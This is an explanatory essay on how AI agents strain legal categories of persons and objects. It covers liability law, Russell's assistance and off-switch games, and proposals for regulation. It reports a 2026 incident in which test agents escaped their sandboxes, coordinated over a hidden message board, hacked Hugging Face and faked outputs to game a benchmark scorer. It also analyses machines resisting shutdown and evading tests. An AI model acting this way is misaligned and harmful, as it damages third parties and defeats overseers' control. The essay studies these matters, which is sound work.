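# Goals, communication and learning in future AI systems, and the strain they put on legal categories

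## Persons, things and AI agents

Most legal systems divide the world into persons, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither. Humans and companies count as persons, while cars, dogs and, for now, AI systems count as objects. The division works well while objects stay under someone's control and do roughly what their owners expect. AI systems now pursue goals over long tasks, exchange messages with people and with each other, and behave in ways that come from training rather than written instructions. Lawyers disagree about how well the old categories fit such systems.

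### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran many copies of the models as separate agents, each with a task from the ExploitGym benchmark and a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the internet. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but over several days some of them found ways to contact each other, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

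OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises for six days to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board that the agents had set up inside a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

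The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally unsolvable, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to get a pass from the scorer anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answers without solving anything, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer ran no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

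Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over the same concern, but took it as permission when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

The head counts deserve more trust than the account of motives, which the researchers inferred from what the agents wrote. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions in advance, and could remove non-public material from the text. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained command outputs that agents had faked, though every fake the researchers found was a small test.

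Still, the incident shows together the features that make AI systems hard to classify in law. The agents had goals, in the sense that they kept adjusting what they did to get a passing score. Lawyers and engineers can call this goal-directed behaviour without deciding whether the system experiences anything. Much of what happened also depended on communication between the agents. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

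The agents had also learned to cheat and to set up a message board. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to do either, and the company traced both habits to training. During one training run that fed into the main model involved, elaborate cheating became more common and the training process rewarded it. In one case, an agent that had to rebuild a software package found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI believes the messaging began as a carry-over from other training, in which it had allowed agents to cooperate. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or what it signified.

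If an OpenAI employee had done all this, the company would have been liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says the law treats an AI agent's break-in very differently, "at least for now" (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The law firm HSF Kramer, in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), found that the victim's duties, such as reporting the breach, are unchanged, but that it is much less clear who is responsible for the agent's acts. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

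### How the law traces harm from objects to persons

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, date the division between persons and objects back to Roman law and the early common law. They surveyed current law and found that AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that the division leaves no "in-between" position for the purpose of establishing rights.

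An object cannot have legal obligations, so when one causes damage, courts look for a person who is liable. The law has developed several ways to identify that person over the centuries.

Liability for defective goods falls primarily on the producer. In the classic case, Donoghue v Stevenson, which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the producer was held liable, not the shop. From the 1980s, European countries went further and introduced special product liability regimes. If an injured person cannot practically sue the producer, they may be able to sue the importer or sometimes the supplier. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says one reason for this design is that it puts responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

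Legal responsibility for harm caused by an animal falls on its owner, often under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Dog owners know that dogs bite and how to prevent it, so few people find this unfair.

A claimant can sue a ship or cargo directly, through an action in rem ("against the thing"). One example is United States v. 422 Casks of Wine (1828), in which nobody thought that the wine had done wrong. The action lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property. It is therefore no precedent for blaming a machine, but it does show that courts can act on an object before they have found its owner.

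When no person can be held liable for a harm, the law has traditionally treated the event as an act of God, and the victim bears the loss.

An employer answers for an employee by a different route from these. An employee is a person and can commit a wrong, which a rule of attribution then makes the employer's too. Such a rule counts one entity's act or state of mind as another's. The same kind of rule governs agents in the older, legal sense. Such an agent has authority to act for someone else, the principal, and what the agent does within that authority binds the principal. An AI agent is an agent only in the engineer's sense. In law it is an object, so it commits no wrong that a court could attribute to the company running it, and a claimant has to find some fault or duty of the company's own. This explains Weil's contrast between the human intruder and the artificial one.

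Alexander and colleagues think the arrangement works best where objects are predictable and under a person's control. They accept that it is adequate, with some strain, for the AI systems of 2025, but doubt that it will stay so.

### Two kinds of legal person

The law distinguishes fictional legal persons from other persons, a distinction that discussions of AI often blur. A fictional legal person is one that the law creates for a purpose and can dissolve. Companies are the standard example. They exist, and are called "fictional" because the law made them. Their rights depend on public policy, and a court can look past a company to the individuals behind it or wind it up.

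The law recognises human beings as persons on a different basis, because of what they are. Alexander and colleagues call this recognition legal identity. It carries rights that a state cannot freely withdraw, including the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

Some cases seem to fall between persons and things. Legislatures and courts have given forms of personality to a river in New Zealand and to temples in India. Alexander and colleagues argue that the person in such cases is always an arrangement of human beings with duties towards the thing and power to sue on its behalf, rather than the river or idol itself. On their view, this arrangement is a fictional person, like a company. Animals remain objects even where welfare laws protect them, so the law can already take account of a creature's welfare without making it a person.

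The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of person to another, which suggests that a legislature could give AI systems a small bundle and add to it later. Alexander and colleagues argue that no number of extra rights would turn a fictional person, which depends on the wills of existing people, into a being that the law recognises for its own sake. On their view, anyone proposing to make AI systems persons has to specify from the start which kind they mean.

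### Agents, autonomy and adaptiveness

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The Law Commission gives the example of a person asking an agent to arrange a holiday. The agent picks a destination, compares hotels, keeps to the budget, books the flights and draws up an itinerary. It may also bargain over the room with the hotel's own agent.

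That example dates from July 2025 and now looks modest. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept up a coordinated operation for days. While active, one of them handed out about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Agents found and combined previously unknown software flaws, and Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI says its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, and expects other developers' models, including freely available ones, to catch up soon.

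The Law Commission names two properties that separate modern AI from older software. Autonomy is the ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. The Commission illustrates both with AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo showed autonomy by choosing its own moves, and adaptiveness by arriving at strategies that nobody had taught it, including a move that expert observers thought was a mistake until it helped AlphaGo later in the game.

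Other lawyers use "autonomous" more loosely. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, defined AI in a draft statement as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the word was meant to cover unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and a user's limited control. A thermostat runs without supervision but behaves predictably, so it helps to distinguish acting alone from acting unpredictably, as the Law Commission does.

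Most of the unpredictability comes from learning. For much of the twentieth century, AI developers wrote human expertise as symbols and rules, which their programs applied. The same input gave the same output. If the output did harm, an investigator could look for the rule responsible and the person who wrote it.

Developers of a machine-learning system choose the data, the training method and what to reward, and the training process then adjusts a very large mathematical function until its performance improves. The resulting behaviour does not come from a rule that a programmer wrote, and it may be something no developer chose or thought of. Inspecting the system afterwards may not help, because the people who built it often cannot say why it produced a given output. Human decisions still shape the behaviour, but they concern how to train, test and release the system, and may be only remotely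 connected to any harm it causes.

AI agents can also learn at more than one stage. OpenAI's agents acquired a habit of cheating in training. During the test, they picked up techniques, and sometimes goals, from messages other agents had posted. A developer who examined the model before the test could have found the habit, but not the messages, which did not yet exist.

### What a court asks after harm

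A court deciding a case about harm usually has to decide who acted, what their state of mind was, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the conduct caused it. Not every claim requires all four, since strict liability, for example, does not require fault.

Communication between agents makes it harder to determine who acted. Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions in the attack. Hundreds of agents took part, and none carried it out from start to finish. Several companies may also be involved, since one can train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. OpenAI filled all of these roles in July 2026, which makes its case simpler than many that will follow.

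An AI system's goals matter legally because many legal wrongs, and most crimes, have a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Goal-directed behaviour looks like intention, but the legal test concerns a person's state of mind, and an AI system is not a person. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish point out in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that the main American statute against computer intrusion assumes human actors, and that no court has yet said how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

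Learning matters most to the question of foreseeability. A defendant in a negligence case can argue that nobody could have expected the system to learn the behaviour that caused the damage. The claimant can reply that one should expect surprises from a system that learns. OpenAI's case is further complicated because some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks before.

Learning also makes causation harder to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is difficult when no one can explain why the system did what it did. The defendant may also argue that the system's unpredicted output broke the chain of causation. Messages between agents lengthen that chain, particularly when the agents belong to different companies.

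A liability gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person is legally answerable for it. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves all its dealings with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements sell more investments and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, but the company did not know about the statements, and it may not have been reckless if the risk had looked remote. The system cannot be guilty because it is not a person, so there may be nobody to convict even though investors have lost money.

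The Law Commission presents this as a possibility, not a prediction. It adds that people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, so a liability gap is a reason to change the law only if leaving it open defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

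## Stuart Russell's case for machines without goals of their own

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants engineers to deal with the legal trouble that starts when AI agents pursue something nobody asked for, before it reaches a court. He argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Russell set out the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and has since proposed laws to go with it.

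### The standard model

AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, where a person is rational if their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. Applied to machines, this means that people define the objective and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell (2022) calls this the standard model in *If We Succeed*. Examples include route planners, which look for the best route to a destination, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

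Russell objects that people can hardly ever state their objectives completely. Checkmate works as a chess program's goal because nothing outside the board matters to the game. A program that recommends medical treatment has to balance the wishes of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody can write them all down beforehand. The machine has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

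Russell's usual real-world example is social media. The algorithms that choose what people see are built to get clicks, and he argues that they learn to make users more predictable instead of just showing them what they like. In his short essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he supports this claim with a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example works better as an illustration than as evidence.

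The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. If a machine has a fixed objective and can foresee someone switching it off, it has a reason to prevent that, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For the same reason, the machine would benefit from acquiring money and computing power, and from misleading anyone who might interfere. Some researchers have replied that a machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, but Russell answers that almost any goal already gives it a reason to resist.

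The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first half of this argument well, because the agents pursued the benchmark's score rather than the skill it was meant to measure.

### Assistance games

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
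3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell means "behaviour" broadly. It includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, and also what people leave alone.

An assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. The simplest version has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises those probabilities as it watches what the person does. The person can therefore choose actions that teach the machine what they want.

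The second principle would achieve nothing without the third. If a machine is unsure which of several objectives is right and has no way to find out, it can do no better than maximise their average. It then behaves exactly like a standard-model machine with that average as its fixed goal. Uncertainty changes behaviour only if more evidence may arrive, because it can then be better to ask, wait, or leave things as they are. Russell and his colleagues have proved, under certain assumptions, that a machine playing such a game is no worse for the person than having no machine, and that it will tend not to disturb things whose value it does not know.

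The principles do not settle whose preferences count. A user may want something that harms a stranger, and Russell lists conflicts between people, including how to treat malicious preferences, among the open problems. Another open problem is that preferences change, so it might be easier for a machine to change what a person wants than to provide it. Russell still supported the approach in November 2026, when, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he proposed that machines stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests ahead of the user's. Much of tort and criminal law sets out the details of a rule like that.

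### Entitlement and agency

Russell's passing remark that machines are "not entitled to pursue their own objectives" matters a good deal to lawyers. He thinks the standard model went wrong by applying to machines a definition of intelligence that suits human beings, who are entitled to pursue their own ends.

Russell assumes, rather than argues, that machines should have no goals of their own. He contrasts them with employees, who have their own interests, which is why employers have to design incentives. If engineers followed his premise, the law could easily keep treating AI systems as objects, since a machine with no interests has nothing for a right to protect. But the premise cannot settle what the law should do if somebody builds a machine that does have interests. Alexander and colleagues' question about legal identity, meaning recognition of a being for what it is, would still arise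 for that machine.

In a footnote, Russell warns that "agent" in AI does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. He uses the word for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats, corporations and nations. In law, however, an agent acts for a principal. A standard-model machine may resemble a legal agent only by luck, when its objective happens to match what its user wants.

An assistance-game machine would come much closer to behaving as a principal expects a human agent to behave. Its whole task is to serve another's interests, and it has reason to check when its instructions are unclear and to stop when told. Despite this similarity in behaviour, the law would still treat the machine as an object.

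### The off-switch game

Russell's best-known evidence that uncertainty makes machines easier to control is a small game-theoretic model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote. In the model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

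Suppose the robot gives the action a probability of 0.8 of being worth +10 to the human, and 0.2 of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the robot waits, a faultless human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone, so it doesn't need a special instruction to defer. It has no survival instinct to overcome, and it would leave the switch alone even if it were fairly confident that the action was good.

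The paper's main theorem generalises this. Let *U* be the action's worth to the human. If the human is rational, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions, E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), and the expected loss from bad ones, E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0). In the example these are 8 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the next best option, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad.

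The proof depends on the human's decision giving the robot information about whether the action is bad. If the off switch worked at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off, so waiting could never beat the better of its other two options, acting and shutting itself down.

Real people make mistakes, and these weaken the result. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action now goes ahead only 1 − *e* of the time, and a bad one slips through *e* of the time. Waiting is worth

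0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds one third. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula for this calculation, which covers any belief the robot might have and allows different error rates for good and bad actions.

A one-third error rate is generous to the human. But the allowance shrinks quickly as the robot grows surer that its action is good:

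| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | about 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot with complete certainty defers only to a human who never errs. They do not think a robot should always defer. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the toddler an off switch.

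This is awkward for Russell's programme, because an assistance-game machine is built to learn what a person wants. As it learns, it becomes more useful but has less reason to accept correction. That may not matter much if its confidence is justified, since a machine that is right 98% of the time seldom needs to be overruled, but it is dangerous if the machine is confident and wrong.

Keeping the machine artificially unsure is a poor solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their model can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch first, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

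### Faulty machines and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine that is confident but mistaken (CIRL is an older name for assistance games). The system has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses a sign in its model of what the human values, and it does not know that such an error is possible. In 5% of all cases, the error leads it to take an action that leaves the human 50 worse off, an average loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so the human loses on average however well they play.

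Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty system interprets the order to shut down through its faulty model and carries on. Carey then tried a system with a hard-wired rule to obey shutdown orders. The human could now expect a gain of 0.9, but this advantage disappeared when Carey added a route that avoided the state in which the switch worked, because the faulty machine took it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down made it shut down even when it was working properly.

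Carey argues that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the machine's model of what they want. The original theorem assumes that this model is sound. He would rather rely on one small, verified component than on an entire system of beliefs being correct. Engineers in other fields tend to think the same way about emergency stops, and regulators could require such a component without settling any argument about machine goals.

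A further weakness appears even when nothing is broken. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption. In its example, a person who wants to delete some files knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old, which it crashes.

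If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the pair's best policy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both want the same thing.

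Garber and colleagues also found that some obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the human and the machine exchange a limited amount, sometimes make the machine defer less. Deference is safe when the human knows everything the machine knows, or when the machine can pass on all it has observed. Neither is likely with an agent that reads thousands of documents in an afternoon. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt proved that an assistance-game machine will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the machine knows whatever the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

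These results support a narrower claim than the one Russell sometimes makes. Uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to accept control that a standard-model machine usually lacks. But this uncertainty does not guarantee that the machine will accept control when its designers have made a mistake or when it has information its overseers lack.

### Assistance games in practice

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) extended this to about 10^400 possible goals, each a different arrangement of blocks in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant cannot see the blueprint and has to work out from the person's actions how to help.

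A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then trained a system to predict the blueprint and the person's next moves. It used those predictions to search for helpful actions, as game-playing programs search for good moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved the human about 65 of 245 actions.

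The assistant also helped real people, who rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. Participants particularly liked how it responded to correction. If someone removed one misplaced block, the assistant would often remove the others of the same kind.

This is good evidence against a common reason for ignoring assistance games, that they are hopelessly hard to compute. It is weaker evidence that they would make a general-purpose agent safe, because the experimenters had the blueprint and could score every block against it. There is no such standard for what a person wants from a business adviser, let alone for what everyone affected by the advice wants.

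Developers build today's leading models differently, first training a model to predict human text and then adjusting it with human feedback to reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives the model an incentive to impress the raters and little reason to stay unsure about what the user wants or to ask. They sketch how developers could train a language model with an assistance game instead, but leave doing so to future work. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that the technology was still "some distance away" from replacing ChatGPT.

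Russell thinks language models are in one respect worse than the standard-model machines he first criticised, which at least have an objective that somebody wrote down. He argues that a model that learns to imitate people will probably acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. His example is the chatbot that tried to persuade a user to marry it. Russell infers this from how training works, but it takes experiments to show what a particular model pursues. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 agents suggests a more mundane explanation, that training had rewarded cheating.

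The law has to deal with the kind of machines Russell wants people to stop building. His design would make some legal questions easier, but hardly any of the systems now raising those questions use it.

### What Russell wants the law to forbid

Russell does not expect companies to change course unprompted. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations do. He called for a licensing regime in a *Guardian* column of 17 June 2026. Licensing would require developers to prove safety beforehand, whereas liability law generally requires the victim to prove the case after something has gone wrong.

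Russell admits that "safe" is too vague to prove, so he starts with plainly unacceptable behaviour, which he calls red lines. His examples include systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and defaming real people. A developer would have to show in advance that its system will not do these things. If the system did one of them anyway, the regulator would take it off the market. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* that Russell also suggested a fine of 10% of the company's annual revenue. Russell accepts that a system could respect every red line and still cause harm.

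Red lines appeal to lawyers because they describe conduct. A regulator would not need to establish what the machine intended, or whether anyone at the company foresaw the result. Red lines resemble strict liability in this respect. They also let the law continue to treat the AI system as an object, so the authorities can withdraw it and require its maker to pay.

The Hugging Face attack clearly crossed the line on breaking into computers. But it happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release might not have covered it.

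*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell, makes a proposal that would apply earlier. It deals with "long-term planning agents", and its main concern is systems that learn from reward and can plan over long periods far better than people can. Such a system aims to maximise its reward. Because the people in charge may withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. The article extends this argument to long-term planning agents that don't learn from reward.

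The five argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, explains that testers can find out whether a system would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to escape. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable system may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well.

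The *Science* article concludes that the law should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. It also proposes mandatory reporting, so that governments know who could try to build them.

OpenAI's experience gives the testing argument mixed support. The July 2026 test exposed dangerous behaviour, so tests can still reveal something about agents at that level. But it did so by allowing a real attack on another company.

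The ban also needs a threshold, which "sufficiently capable" does not specify. One possible threshold is a limit on the computing power used in training. Takayuki Osogami objects in *Position* (2025) that an agent can gain much of its ability from the computing it does while running. Osogami would instead regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own.

### Feasibility, cost and enforcement

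According to Russell, the companies' main objection is that no one can comply. Developers cannot say with confidence what a large neural network will never do, so a law requiring them to do so would amount to a ban.

Russell agrees about the facts but denies that they excuse the companies. He asks his audience to imagine that the aviation industry had abandoned aeroplanes and bred enormous birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating people or dropping them in the sea, and the breeders complain that the standard is impossible to meet. Russell says that AI companies likewise chose a technology about which nobody can give guarantees, and that the public should not have to bear the consequences.

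The story is a fair answer to the claim that regulators must accept whatever industry can manage. It is less helpful for judging what regulation would sacrifice, because it assumes that the safer alternative, the aeroplane, already exists. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade the field would return from giant neural networks to systems with parts that engineers can analyse. So far the most capable systems are still built on neural networks. A legislature that adopted his standard today would give up a great deal for an alternative that has so far been shown to work in Minecraft. As a fallback, Russell suggests a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He thinks this would be fairly easy to prove safe and still very valuable, though it could not do everyday tasks such as booking a holiday.

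Other objections concern regulation. At the London conference where Russell proposed the 10% fine, the NATO official David van Weel said that rules based on current AI would be obsolete in two years. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, feared that heavy regulation would leave Western countries dependent on China. Roeland Decorte, who runs a start-up, doubted that regulators would ever have the expertise to know what is inside an algorithm.

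Red lines hold up fairly well against van Weel's and Decorte's objections. A ban on breaking into other people's computers does not go out of date when the technology changes, and an official can enforce it without understanding the model. A requirement to prove compliance in advance holds up less well, because someone has to be able to judge the proof. On cost, Russell replies that a serious failure would hurt the whole industry and not only the company responsible, which gives companies a reason to want common standards early.

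Younger's worry about competition is harder to dismiss, and Russell partly shares it. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes his view that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but cannot alone, because investors would replace them. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he recalls one chief executive telling him that governments would not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell concludes that states have to impose the limits. States face the same problem with each other, however, and he accepts that the limits need international agreement. He expects agreement to be achievable because no government wants to lose control of its machines, and cites the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals as a precedent.

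Russell is least confident about enforcement. Someone who wants to do harm can ignore the approved designs, and he notes that the world's record against malicious software gives little reason for optimism. Freely downloadable models make enforcement harder. In his Senate statement, he suggested that every copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he also said in the statement that users can easily remove the safeguards from such models. They could probably remove the shutdown code too.

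Russell proposes moving the safeguard from the software to the chip. Computers today will run nearly any program they receive. He would have the hardware refuse a program unless it came with a mathematical proof that it satisfied the safety rules, which the chip could check by itself using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. Daily Baltic reports that by November 2026 he was describing an unremovable security lock that manufacturers would build in during production, arguing that nobody can contain the software after its release.

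A lock of this kind would work without the goodwill of users, but it would need the cooperation of chip makers everywhere and would not affect chips already in use. Nobody can yet write the necessary proof for a large language model, so a chip that required one would not run any of these models.

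## The view that existing law is enough

Russell wants to change the machines, but other scholars think courts can cope with the existing ones because the law has long dealt with harm that no person intended. Courts convict companies of crimes even though companies have no minds, and they make employers pay for mistakes the employers did not know their staff were making. These scholars see no need for a new kind of legal person, because people chose to train and run each AI system and courts can judge those choices.

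### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fact that liability often depends on intent. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Copyright law allows higher damages for wilful copying, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If a company gives a job to a program, a claimant who has to prove intent may find none, and the company could escape liability for something an employee would have been liable for.

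The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin would close this loophole with two methods that courts already use. The first is to ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they were actually thinking. If a person knows that an act is practically certain to injure somebody, tort law treats them as having intended the injury. The second is to disregard state of mind and judge conduct by an objective standard. A driver is liable for driving less carefully than a reasonable person would, even if they meant well.

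Under the first method, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under the second, the law would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Some jobs, such as looking after another person's money as a trustee, carry a higher duty, and a company that used a program for such a job would owe that duty too. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with a machine.

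In some cases this makes the rule for AI stricter than the rule for people. A newspaper that carelessly prints a falsehood about a senator is not liable, because carelessness falls short of actual malice, but a company whose carelessly designed model produced the same falsehood would be. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the law protects careless speakers because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet about things worth saying, whereas a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. The US Supreme Court gave the same reason for protecting speakers in Counterman v. Colorado, when it required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats understood that the messages were threatening.

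The program's readers might still lose useful information. Ayres and Balkin answer that free-speech law generally sets the same standard whether it protects speakers or listeners. But the company behind the program can fear lawsuits even if the program cannot, and may block true and useful statements about public figures.

### A false list of crimes

Their first worked example is defamation. Person A asks a chatbot to list person B's crimes, and the chatbot produces a list, with dates, of crimes that never happened. In a similar real dispute, a man sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 because ChatGPT had wrongly stated that he had been accused of embezzling money from a foundation.

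It makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to check sources before publishing and a language model does not work that way. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, so B's claim is against the designers. The court asks whether the designers took reasonable care to reduce the risk of such statements. That covers how they chose the training material, whether they tested for the problem and filtered harmful output, and whether they dealt with new faults. They should also have warned users if the risk was high, although a warning does not excuse careless design.

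A becomes liable only if A publishes the list. Because A is a human with intentions, ordinary defamation law applies, with two adjustments. If B is a public figure and A wrote the prompt to get damaging material, whether or not it was true, the court should treat that as actual malice. And since a reasonable user knows that chatbots produce false statements, A should take reasonable steps to check the list before passing it on. Ayres and Balkin expect this duty to weaken if models become reliable. If A is an AI agent, the court returns to the question of product design.

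So B should win against a company that ran no tests and had no filter, but would lose against one that took every reasonable step, however much damage the list did. The example relies only on reasonable care, not on ascribed intention, the first of the two methods.

### Intent as a legal tool

In their May 2026 article *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay see less need to avoid the question of machine intent. They argue that courts use legal intent for particular purposes, which differ from one area of law to another, and that it was never a description of what goes on in someone's mind.

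Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a given purpose without deciding whether it has a mind, because they already infer, impute and sometimes invent intent. In contract law, intent separates binding promises from casual talk. The seller in Lucy v. Zehmer (1954) said he had been joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but he lost because his words and conduct had looked serious. In criminal law, intent separates deliberate wrongdoing from accident, but courts usually infer it from conduct. They convict companies by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company, or by adding together what several employees knew. In tort law, intent identifies conduct that deserves wider liability.

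They separate three questions that arguments about AI often run together:

- Status: is the system a legal person, with rights of its own?
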